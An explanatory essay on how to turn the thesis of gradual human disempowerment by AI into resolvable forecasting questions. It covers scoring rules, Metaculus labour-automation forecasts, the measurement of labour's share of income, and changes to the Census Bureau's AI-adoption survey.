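# Turning slow AI-driven social change into forecasting questions that can be resolved

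## Why a slow loss of human influence is hard to forecast

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, as AI replaces human participation. Jan Kulveit and co-authors set it out under that name in January 2025. Older accounts of AI catastrophe describe a very capable system seizing control quickly, but gradual disempowerment requires no takeover. The steps can be ordinary choices, such as a company buying cheaper AI labour, a ministry buying a faster way to process claims, or a teenager picking the more entertaining video.

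The argument is that people have so far had influence over large institutions because those institutions needed them. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. AI that does the work better or more cheaply weakens that influence. In the economy, a firm that replaces its clerks, and later their managers, no longer has to bargain with either. In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read and watch, and stories and habits can then spread whether or not they benefit the people who adopt them. A state that lives on taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and co-authors add that these changes reinforce one another, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of the gain on shaping law and public opinion, which lets them replace more.

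Crowd-forecasting platforms and prediction markets both provide probabilities for claims about the future. A crowd-forecasting platform, such as Metaculus, collects probabilities from many people and combines them, without trading. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and they read the prices as probabilities. Before either can be used, someone has to turn the claim into a question that can be resolved.

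### How platforms and markets work

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a date and rules precise enough that its answer will not be in dispute. These rules, called resolution criteria, usually name a resolution source, which is the dataset, publication or panel used to settle the question. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise question writers to define their terms pedantically, to prefer numbers that a reliable body publishes regularly, and to provide for the case in which that body stops publishing. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve. It also recommends a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event had happened.

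When the date comes, the platform scores everyone who forecast. The simplest common rule is the Brier score, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives as a squared error:

Brier score = (q − Y)²

Here q is the forecast probability, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. (Some writers add up the errors on both outcomes, which doubles every figure, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the manual of a statistics library, explains. A 50% forecast costs 0.25 on one convention and 0.5 on the other.)

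The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 30% and reports 30% therefore expects to score 0.21, while reporting 10% would give a worse expected score of 0.25. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability assigned to the correct outcome, applied to whether a fair die will land on six. Reporting an honest 17% earns 0.72 on average, but reporting 5% earns 0.80.

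Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is also proper. It says it does so because log scores are more sensitive to outcomes with probabilities under 10% or over 90%. For example, if one person gives a rare event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9.

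Prediction markets reward forecasters with profit instead of a score. A trader who thinks an event has a 40% chance, and finds a one-dollar contract on it selling for 30 cents, expects to make 10 cents on 30. That is an excellent return if the contract pays next month. If it pays in fourteen years, the return is about 2% a year, which a savings account may well beat. *Scoring Rules*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, lists one drawback of profit as discouraging people from forecasting long-term questions.

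### "Will humans be disempowered by 2040?"

A forecasting question needs an answer that someone can look up on a known date. The most direct question about a loss of human influence, "Will humans be disempowered by 2040?", doesn't meet this requirement because nearly every word in it is unclear.

A forecasting question about humans losing influence needs a definition of which humans have to lose it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that a group of people might use AI systems to seize power and so disempower everyone else. The question's writer has to decide whether that would resolve it as Yes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* holds that the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment thesis either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. On that view, the least likely outcome the question might cover is one in which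 all humans lose influence through gradual change alone, and a writer who means only that outcome would have to exclude the others explicitly.

"Disempowered" is worse, because it has no agreed unit. Bales distinguishes power over others from power to do things, and a person can gain one while losing the other. Someone in 2040 with an AI doctor and an AI lawyer might be able to do far more than their grandparents could, but have far less say over the laws they live under. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts individual loss of agency, domination by other people, humanity's loss of steering ability and cultural drift away from human origins all as disempowerment. Nobody has a way to weigh these against each other. The starting point is also unclear. A commenter under another LessWrong post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, asks whether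 the typical person today is empowered by their society. If the answer is "not very", a clairvoyant looking at 2040 would need to know how much more power that person must lose to count as disempowered.

The deadline "by 2040" suits an event, such as an election or a treaty, but gradual disempowerment involves no such event. A deadline also cannot establish that a loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence together with the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it, and notes that judging the loss involves normative choices about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. An official resolving the question in January 2041 could perhaps observe that people had little influence, but would still have to forecast whether they would ever regain it.

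A slow loss of human influence is hard to forecast because it has many causes, which may counteract each other. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and co-authors for describing only feedback that reinforces the decline. People interpret what is happening to them and organise, as the Luddites did in 1811 and American screenwriters did in 2023, and countries with different institutions adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička therefore expects trajectories that branch, stall or reverse, and thinks a smooth global decline is unlikely. Even if that conclusion is wrong, question writers face the possibility that influence will be falling in one country and rising in another on the resolution date, and that published evidence of a decline might provoke resistance that ends it.

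Finally, if people had lost influence, the sources used to resolve the question would be less reliable. Those sources are usually statistical offices, courts and newspapers, which are among the institutions people would have lost influence over.

A question writer could keep the vague wording and appoint judges to resolve it. *Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council", a panel that gives a subjective judgement on questions no dataset can settle. It notes that platforms differ in how readily they accept such questions, since Metaculus wants explicit and rigorous ones while Manifold Markets allows almost anything. A council would produce an answer, but forecasters would be predicting the opinions of some panellists in 2041, who would still have to decide what the vague wording meant.

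The other fix is to split the question into narrower ones. Metaculus gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that does not easily pass the clairvoyance test. It suggests asking instead whether the United States will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether publicly held debt will pass 200% of GDP. A clairvoyant could answer each of these. But a country could lose first place in GDP because a more populous country grew rich, even if its own power hardly declined.

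### Rigour against relevance

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in forecasting questions. Questions about short-run indicators resolve quickly and cleanly, but people can argue indefinitely about whether they bear on the long-run risk. Questions about the risk itself are clearly relevant but may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act on the answer. Karger and colleagues think no single question avoids this trade-off, so they recommend a portfolio of questions whose weaknesses offset one another.

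Part of the portfolio that Karger and colleagues propose would be clusters of early-warning indicators. Their example is a scenario in which AI causes major dislocation in white-collar work by 2040, for which experts in 2015 nominated three early signs. The organisers had asked for signs that would correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other, so that each would add new information. Karger and colleagues admit there is no objective way to check that the experts picked well. For questions that resolve too late for scores to be useful, they propose reciprocal scoring, in which teams predict each other's forecasts.

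They also offer a way to estimate relevance before anything resolves. Ask a panel of superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of unusual accuracy in past tournaments) for the probability of the long-run outcome X if some nearer event A happens, and again if A does not happen. Then compute

Evidence Ratio = |mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not A)| ÷ (ε + average spread within the two groups of answers)

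where the spread is a standard deviation across forecasters and ε is a small constant. The ratio is high when A would move people's forecasts a long way and they agree on where it would move them. In an illustration with made-up figures, A is AI systems scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045. The forecast for X is 45% with A and 10% without it, a gap of 35 percentage points. If the typical spread among forecasters were 10 points, the ratio would be about 3.5. When A is instead the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, the forecast for X is 15% either way and the ratio is zero.

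*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the best figure for how severe the trade-off is in practice. The project brought together two groups who disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and searched for questions, resolving by 2030, whose answers might bring them closer. The median pair of participants was 22.7 percentage points apart, and one of the best questions the project found would be expected to close that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%. The researchers warn that the size of this effect is hard to judge, because they knew of no earlier project that had applied such measures to AI questions. A dozen independent questions of the same quality would be worth having, but the questions they examined that would resolve by 2030 would leave most of the disagreement in place.

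That project concerned catastrophe in general. According to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, the process happens in small steps, some of which should be visible early. This might make it easier to forecast, but the early steps look much like those of ordinary, welcome automation.

### The proposed metrics, and the trouble with adoption figures

In section 6.2 of their paper, Kulveit and co-authors propose measures for the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they suggest labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates, and the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI systems. For the state, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether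 people can still understand it, and the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security services. Statistical offices have published labour's share for decades, but someone would have to define most of the other measures and collect the data. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, already aims to gather indicators of AI's influence over work, culture and government.

The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the most damaging short objection to this programme, arguing that many of the proposed measures do not distinguish empowering from disempowering uses of AI. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything that matters, and many would say they have gained. Adoption figures would rise in either case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Kulveit and co-authors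 make it a research priority to tell beneficial augmentation from harmful displacement, and to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. But a forecasting question needs data that show this distinction by the resolution date, and at present such data are mostly unavailable.

The post suggests several supplements. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given sector, or ask them directly whether they feel disempowered. They could check whether people can predict how a system will behave, since on this account an artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered in a way that someone sifting through a prompt's outputs is not. They could also test whether human overseers rubber-stamp decisions, by sending them some that they ought to flag and counting how many they miss.

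Self-reports look like the easiest measure to turn into a survey series, but there is now some evidence against relying on them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "situational disempowerment", the kind that happens to one person in one exchange. According to *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's account of the study, users tend to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they appear to have acted on the output. A survey could therefore record rising satisfaction during the loss of influence it was meant to detect. The study has limits as evidence about society, though, and *Who's in Charge?* describes the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and co-authors write about as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything a single conversation can contain.

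The test for rubber-stamping comes closest to something a question could resolve on, because it measures the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Another commenter under the post points out that it only finds the failures its designers expect. An official who spots the error but keeps quiet for fear of liability may pass the test and still exercise no control.

Theorists have tried to define influence directly. One measure, POWER, is roughly how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many goals it might have. Another, empowerment, is how much information an agent's actions carry about the future states of its surroundings. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) finds both inadequate. POWER requires an assumption about which goals are likely, and it confuses control with luck, since someone who gets large rewards whatever they do has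 high POWER but controls nothing. Empowerment avoids those faults but does not account for what people want, so a loss of empowerment does not show how much less they can get of what they value. The LessWrong post argues more simply against using such measures as a target, on the grounds that an AI that gives you a remote control to the universe without telling you what the buttons do has not empowered you much.

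Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, apply voting theory to the loss of human influence. A coalition is decisive if its members can together determine the outcome, and minimal if it would stop being decisive on losing any member. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who is in them. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten in all. If AI systems replace two of the directors, only one of the ten is still entirely human, and three contain a single human. Counting coalitions would distinguish this board from one where AI systems draft the papers but don't vote, even though usual measures of adoption could be the same for both. Drafting the papers can confer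 power too, and Moon and Boudreaux treat control of the agenda as a separate pathway by which people lose agency. Their report also finds no widely accepted metrics of this erosion, and recommends that governments and organisations begin tracking coalitions. Because no such data series exists yet, a forecasting question written today could not cite one.

### Three routes and four checks

Question writers have meanwhile relied on the measures available to them. Turning a vague concern into a forecasting question with resolution criteria is called operationalization, and question writers have done this for gradual disempowerment in three main ways, which they often combine.

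The simplest kind of question uses a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that cannot be measured directly. The question writer picks a figure that somebody already publishes and asks what it will be in a given year. An indicator threshold is a level of a metric, fixed in advance, that the writer treats as a sign of a larger change if it is crossed. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* is an attempt at this. A conditional question asks about an outcome but counts only if a stated condition is met, for instance what unemployment will be in 2035 if AI has by then reached some level of ability. This lets people who disagree about the pace of AI forecast its social effects under a shared assumption, but their forecasts are not scored if the condition fails.

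Four checks reveal most of the problems a question can have, whichever route its author takes. An invented question can illustrate them: "What share of the hundred most-streamed songs of 2035 will AI systems have made?" It is a reasonable extension of the cultural metrics that Kulveit and co-authors propose.

A question about AI-made songs on a hundred-song chart would be hard to resolve. The chart will presumably exist, but unless record companies or streaming services disclose which songs AI made, someone will have to guess for each of the hundred. That would take longer than the fifteen minutes Metaculus allows for resolving a question.

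The adoption objection also applies to this question as a measure of human influence. A chart full of AI songs might mean that listeners have stopped shaping their own music, or that thousands of people who never learned an instrument can now make some. The question doesn't distinguish between these, so a forecast of 60% would mean opposite things to readers who interpret the chart differently.

A measure may lose its meaning before the question's resolution date. By 2035 nearly every recording may involve AI somewhere, even if only in the mixing, so "made by AI" could come to describe all recordings or none. The risk grows if people start to care about the figure, because a measure tends to lose its meaning once people aim at it (Goodhart's law).

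Several parties could change the outcome of a forecasting question about AI-made songs on a streaming chart. The streaming service could change how it counts plays, a label could hide or advertise its use of AI, and anyone with enough automated accounts could push songs up the chart. Metaculus tells question authors to imagine stakes high enough to tempt someone to interfere with events in order to change the resolution, and to generally avoid questions for which that interference would be illegal or harmful. Interfering with a song chart would do little harm, but the harm would be greater for a figure that governments used to decide how far AI may replace officials, because the agencies and companies with the most to gain from a reassuring number might also be the ones that report it.

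## Employment and labour's share of income: Metaculus's labour forecasts

Labour's share of national income comes closest to a ready-made forecasting question among the measures that Kulveit and co-authors propose, because statistical offices already publish it. Forecasters have been predicting it since April 2026 for Metaculus's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a public page of forecasts about AI and work in the United States up to 2035.

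The forecasts come from a tournament of 93 questions, on subjects from the number of nurses to the number of humanities degrees. Anyone can enter. Five Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus recruits for their accuracy over at least 75 scored questions, also take part and must explain their reasoning. The prizes total $35,000: $5,000 for comments made in 2026, $10,000 for accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 for accuracy on longer-term questions. Metaculus will award the accuracy prizes in 2031 and 2036. Before 2031, the only prizes are for comments, which Metaculus judges on their reasoning rather than their accuracy.

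Questions about particular jobs resolve using the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS)'s annual count of employment in 830 occupations. Metaculus chose fifteen groups of these occupations. It wanted large occupations, some that researchers rate as highly exposed to AI and some that they don't, and jobs that the press had discussed. It also wanted enough variety for most visitors to find something close to their own work. The BLS advises caution in using this count to measure trends because its categories change, so the resolution criteria map any later categories back to those of 2025.

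Metaculus combines the forecasts by taking a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. One extreme forecast hardly moves the median, and old forecasts gradually stop counting.

### The forecasts in October 2026

In October 2026 the Hub's main page showed median forecasts for total US employment of +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030 and −4% by 2035, all relative to 2025. A separate Metaculus statistics dashboard, with data from 18 October, showed −0.04%, −0.74% and −3.32% for the same years. The dashboard lags the platform, so their figures can differ. In both sets, forecasters expect little change by 2030 and a fall of 3 or 4% by 2035. Metaculus reports that the BLS projects growth of about 3% over the next decade.

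These are the dashboard's main figures for the whole economy:

| Quantity | Median, 2030 | Median, 2035 | Middle half of the forecast, 2035 | Forecasters, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment, change from 2025 | −0.7% | −3.3% | −12.8% to +3.5% | 53 |
| Median hourly wage, change from 2025 | +1.7% | +3.3% | −2.9% to +9.8% | 33 |
| Average weekly hours | 38.1 | 36.5 | 32.5 to 38.8 | 41 |
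| Labour productivity, change from 2025 | +15.3% | +29.3% | +20.2% to +41.0% | 36 |
| Labour's share of national income | 57.8% | 54.9% | 50.7% to 58.9% | 45 |

The forecasters disagree with the BLS less than it seems, because they give slightly more than a one-in-four chance to employment growing at least as fast as the BLS projects.

It's also unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. Metaculus treats the BLS projection as a baseline for a world with little AI, so it attributes the gap mainly to AI. Its conditional forecasts support only part of this. If AI stopped improving at roughly its 2026 level, the median forecast is that employment would fall 0.8% by 2035, which would close about 2.5 points of the 6.3-point gap. The other 3.8 points might come from existing AI spreading through the economy, which one Pro Forecaster expects to have wide but shallow effects, or from pessimism unrelated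 to AI. Fear of a recession doesn't seem to explain them, since the median forecast is still a 3.05% fall if GDP grows. Different numbers of people answered each question, so these subtractions are rough.

The medians are also still changing. The forecast for restaurant servers in 2035 fell from +8.2% in Metaculus's 5 June data to −6.2% by October. Over the same months, the forecast for labour's share in 2035 fell from 57.1% to 54.9%, while the number of people forecasting it rose from 28 to 45. Some of that change may reflect who was forecasting rather than anything they had learned.

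An identity connects the forecasts for pay, productivity and labour's share. The economist econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives it as:

change in labour's share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

Here each term is a percentage, and pay means average hourly compensation. At the Hub's launch Metaculus put labour's current share at 62.1%, so a share of 54.9% in 2035 would be a fall of about 12%. If productivity rises by 29% over the same period, average pay after inflation has to rise by about 14%. But the forecast for the median wage is only +3.3%, presumably adjusted for inflation, because a 3% rise in ordinary dollars over ten years would be a severe pay cut. These forecasts come from separate questions, and they are consistent only if high earners, or benefits that wage figures leave out, pull average pay well above the median wage.

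### Which labour share?

A labour share of 54.9% in 2035 could be good or bad news for workers, depending on which measure the question uses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's figure of 49.6%, which is workers' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of income. A share of 54.9% in 2035 would be a gain for workers on either of these measures, but a large loss from a starting point of 62.1%.

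Metaculus' *What will the labor share of national income (%) be* refers to national income in its title, but in June 2026 its web address referred to gross domestic income. The starting figure of 62.1% suggests that the title is right. National income leaves out depreciation, the wear on buildings and machines, so the same pay makes up a larger share of it than of gross domestic income. A forecaster who used gross domestic income by mistake would start at least nine points too low, which is more than the decline that the median forecaster expects.

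The series also cover different sectors. The BLS figure covers non-farm businesses, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025, and excludes government, charities and households. If AI replaced half the officials in every ministry, the BLS's headline labour share wouldn't record it, although this is one of the changes that Kulveit and co-authors worry about most.

Self-employment is harder to deal with, because nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work and how much is profit. The BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Suppose a freelance illustrator works 1,500 hours a year and earns $60,000, or $40 an hour, the same rate as employees in the sector. If AI image generators then halve the illustrator's income, but the illustrator's hours and employees' pay stay the same, the BLS would still count $60,000 as labour income.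 The method therefore misses falling pay among freelancers, who may be among the first to compete with AI. Dividing employees' pay by total income counts none of the illustrator's earnings as labour income, so this measure would fall if a publisher turned its staff into contractors for the same pay.

The BLS also revises its figures. In June, when the first quarter's data were the latest, Scheid's *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (2026) reported a share of 54.1%. After the second-quarter figure came out, Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gave 53.7% for the first quarter. In November, The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that the third quarter's 53.0% was the lowest on record. The second quarter's figure had earlier been 52.8%, so the BLS must have revised it upwards.

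A yes-or-no question about a new record could therefore have resolved differently depending on the date someone checked. Manifold's *Will labor's share of income decline in 2025?* leaves much less room for dispute because it specifies a sector, a source and the two quarters to compare. The source is a BLS series on the page *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) in FRED, a Federal Reserve database. The series is an index set to 100 in 2017, not a percentage. In March 2026 it showed 97.9 for the first quarter of 2025 and 95.2 for the fourth. That fall is several times larger than the revision to the first quarter of 2026. A revision of half a point hardly matters to a forecast of the level in 2035 whose middle half spans eight points, so the choice of series is by far the bigger risk.

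### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

Forecasters don't give labour's share a single probability. They submit a curve showing how likely they think each value is, and Metaculus applies its logarithmic rule to the height of the curve at the value that occurs:

Log score = ln f(y)

Here f is the forecaster's probability density and y is the outcome. Higher is better. Another common rule, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), extends the Brier score. It treats the forecast as answers to endless yes-or-no questions, such as whether the share will be below 50%, below 51% and so on, and adds up the squared errors:

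CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome would be x or lower, and the bracketed term is 1 if the outcome was x or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Both scoring rules are proper.

Suppose two people forecast labour's share of income in 2035 with bell curves centred on 55%. One uses a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the other uses 6, roughly the spread of the Metaculus crowd.

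| Outcome | Log score, confident | Log score, cautious | CRPS, confident | CRPS, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −1.6 | −2.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 49% | −6.1 | −3.2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Under both rules, the confident forecaster scores better than the cautious one if the share turns out to be 55% and worse if it is 49%. The penalty for the miss is much larger under the logarithmic rule. The dashboard's figures imply that the question covers a range of 30 points, and someone who spread their probability evenly across it would get a logarithmic score of −3.4 whatever the outcome. At 49%, the cautious forecaster scores only slightly better than that. The Hub's main page reports only medians and omits the spread, which has a large effect on a forecaster's score.

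### Does labour's share track bargaining power?

Workers who are hard to replace can bargain for higher pay, and their wages then fund unions and political donations. If AI makes them easier to replace, they should lose some of this influence, and their share of income should fall. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) treats the figure as an indicator of the balance of power between labour and capital. This interpretation has some historical support, as econjared notes that before 2000 labour's share tended to rise as unemployment fell, because workers could push for more.

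Economic theory also predicts that AI should lower labour's share. *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, explains this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between labour and capital when their relative cost changes. Suppose labour receives 60% of income and capital 40%, and the cost of capital relative to wages halves. With an elasticity of 1, firms use twice as much capital per worker, and both shares stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, they use four times as much, so capital's income doubles relative to labour's and labour's share drops to about 43%. Prakken argues that AI agents raise the elasticity because they can replace some workers almost perfectly, and that the price of these agents is falling fast.

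He also finds that this hasn't happened yet. The BLS divides pay by the full value of output, including taxes on production and imports that neither workers nor owners receive. These taxes include customs duties, which have recently surged in the US. Suppose workers get 55, owners 40 and the tax office 5, so labour's share is 55%. If customs duties add 2 to the total and nothing else changes, the share drops to 53.9%, even though no workers have been replaced. Prakken removes these taxes and finds no decline between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. His series ends before the BLS's record low in the second quarter, so it doesn't rule out an effect since then.

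Inflation has a similar effect. According to BLS figures for the business sector, hourly pay rose by 3.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, productivity by 2.1% and the price of output by 4.7%. By econjared's identity, labour's share fell by about 3.3%, or a little under two percentage points. If prices had risen by 2.4%, as they did in 2025, and pay had still risen by 3.5%, the share would have fallen by only 1%. Most of that year's decline therefore came from faster inflation, which econjared attributes to a war.

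Some of the longer decline reflects a change in how income is classified. For decades US tax law has encouraged business owners to reorganise their firms so that profits pass through to their personal tax returns, and income that once counted as an owner's salary now counts as profit. The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, whose work econjared describes, attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share to this. The owners made the change for tax reasons, not to influence a national statistic. If a government tied a tax or a rule on AI to labour's share, firms would have one more reason to reclassify income.

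*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines whether the latest fall is unusual. After the pandemic the share fell to 1.6 percentage points below its earlier level. The researchers find that it followed much the same path as in earlier business cycles, and that the decline came from within industries, not from a shift towards industries that employ fewer people. They see little evidence that the share will behave differently in future. This counts against AI as the main cause so far, but the industry breakdown covers 2019 to 2024, and AI that replaced workers across many industries would also produce declines within them. Scheid, by contrast, names AI as a leading contributor since the pandemic, alongside older explanations such as globalisation and the market power of very large companies, and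 the labour share can't settle that disagreement.

Influence can also fall while pay holds up. The Hub's forecasters expect 11% fewer software developers in 2035, earning 13% more. Frazier and Turan (2026), discussing the forecasts with Metaculus' chief executive, call this combination a "wage paradox". Higher demand for the best developers could cause it, but so could the loss of lower-paid jobs. In a team earning $60,000, $70,000, $90,000, $120,000 and $200,000, the median salary is $90,000. If the firm replaces the two lowest-paid members with AI, the median rises to $120,000 without anyone getting a raise. Labour's share of income can mislead in a similar way. It counts executives' bonuses and cleaners' wages alike, so it could rise if bonuses grew faster than the economy while cleaners' wages fell behind.

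Government benefits can maintain a family's income even if it loses all its work. The Hub's forecasters expect the resources of a family at the 20th percentile to rise slightly, from 1.24 times a poverty threshold in 2030 to 1.28 times by 2035. Metaculus explains that they expect government benefits to keep pace with the basic needs of poorer households. A family living on benefits may be no poorer than one living on wages, but it can't go on strike, and it may have little say in the decisions that determine its income. This is the most serious weakness in using income as a proxy for gradual disempowerment, because a state could maintain household incomes while its citizens lost the means to make it continue.

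### What AI itself earns

Labour's share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. The rest includes profits, rent, interest and taxes, so a fall in labour's share doesn't show whether workers lost income to AI, landlords or customs duties. A direct measure of AI's share of output could separate these cases. It could also show AI taking over work while labour's share stayed flat, for example if the gains came at the expense of other kinds of capital.

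No statistical office publishes such a measure, partly because national accounts assign income to the employees, owners, lenders and governments that receive it, and AI systems don't receive any. Suppose a law firm spends $3 million a year on paralegals, replaces them with AI that costs $1 million, and bills its clients the same amount as before. The partners' profit rises by $2 million, and the AI company spends its $1 million on staff, computing and a return to its investors. The accounts would eventually record all of these payments but wouldn't attribute any of them to AI.

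Someone would also have to define AI's share. In the law firm, it could be the $1 million the AI cost or the $3 million cost of the work it replaced. If a lawyer keeps her job and uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, there's no obvious way to divide the output between her and the AI. The nearest official figures, such as those from the Census Bureau's survey of AI use, cover how many firms use AI, not how much of their output it produces. Even a good estimate wouldn't show who directs the AI, since thousands of small businesses could account for the same amount of output as a single conglomerate.

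### What forecasters think the official figures miss

Some of the Hub's forecasters doubt that official figures will capture changes in working time. They use the term "dark leisure" for time that people spend at work doing something else, because AI has finished the job early and they have no incentive to tell their employer. If someone with a 38-hour week now needs only 30 hours to do the same work and keeps quiet about it, the statistics will still record 38 hours and no gain in productivity. The worker has eight more hours a week to use as they like, and the employer doesn't yet know that fewer people could do the same work. One forecaster says that by the 2030s the BLS may be recording activities as work that would look more like leisure to many people today.

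One forecaster also doubts that AI was the main cause of most of the job losses attributed to it so far, including layoffs at technology companies. An employment question avoids this dispute because it resolves on the number of jobs, whatever caused any losses, but further evidence is then needed to tell whether AI affected that number.

Metaculus reports that 15% of US workers used AI every day as of May 2026, and the median forecast is 53% for 2030 and 66% for 2035. But surveys may miss some of this use. Forecasters point out that some workers think of AI only as chatbots and may not realise how many of their everyday tools already contain it. As companies build AI into more software, the number of people using it could grow much faster than the number who say they do.

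## The share of firms using AI: a survey that changed its question

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau publishes the share of American firms that say they use AI. The frequent updates and very large sample make this a convenient source for resolving forecasting questions. But the Bureau has changed the survey question twice since November 2025, and the first change raised the reported share from about 10% to more than 17%.

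### Who answers, and what the Bureau asks

The figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau began in 2022. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025) puts the sample at about 1.2 million businesses, representing all employers except farms. The Bureau splits them into six panels of roughly 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets a voluntary questionnaire every twelve weeks for a year.

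Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It gave machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. Firms could answer "yes", "no" or "do not know", and the published share is the percentage that said yes.

The Bureau also asks whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives a forecast of the series. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June matched this. Firms' forecasts were less accurate in the third quarter of 2023, when, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, they expected the share to grow by more than 25% in six months and it grew by 14%. Someone forecasting the series a few months ahead could reasonably start from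 these expectations, though firms can't foresee a new questionnaire.

A different panel of firms answers each time, which accounts for some of the movement between releases. The share fell from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% two weeks later, and it's unlikely that so many firms stopped using AI in that time. To deal with this, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averages six consecutive releases, which counts each panel once. A question writer could do the same.

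Sources can also date the same survey data differently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for 3 May, the day the Bureau finished collecting those answers. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the same data by the consultancy Kent Applied, dates each figure by the end of the fortnight that firms were describing, and shows 19.5% for 3 May. A question about whether the figure for that day would be above 19.6% could defensibly resolve yes using the Bureau's figure or no using Kent Applied's.

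### One question, two answers

On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether firms used AI "in any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* explains that the old wording could miss AI use, because a software company may not think of itself as producing goods, and a firm that used AI only in its finance department could truthfully answer no. Ramp sells spending software and publishes a rival index of AI adoption, so it had an interest in criticising the Bureau's figure. But the Bureau itself contrasts the old wording with simple tasks such as drafting emails, which supports the criticism.

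The first result under the new wording was 17.3%. The share reached 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October.

Suppose a platform had asked at the start of 2025, "Will at least 15% of firms use AI by the end of 2025?", and named the Census survey as its resolution source without quoting the wording. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, estimates that the old series was rising by 4.4 percentage points a year before it ended in early October. Extending that trend to the end of December gives about 11%, which would resolve the question No. However, the Bureau published a figure of 17.7% for the fortnight ending 28 December, which would resolve it Yes.

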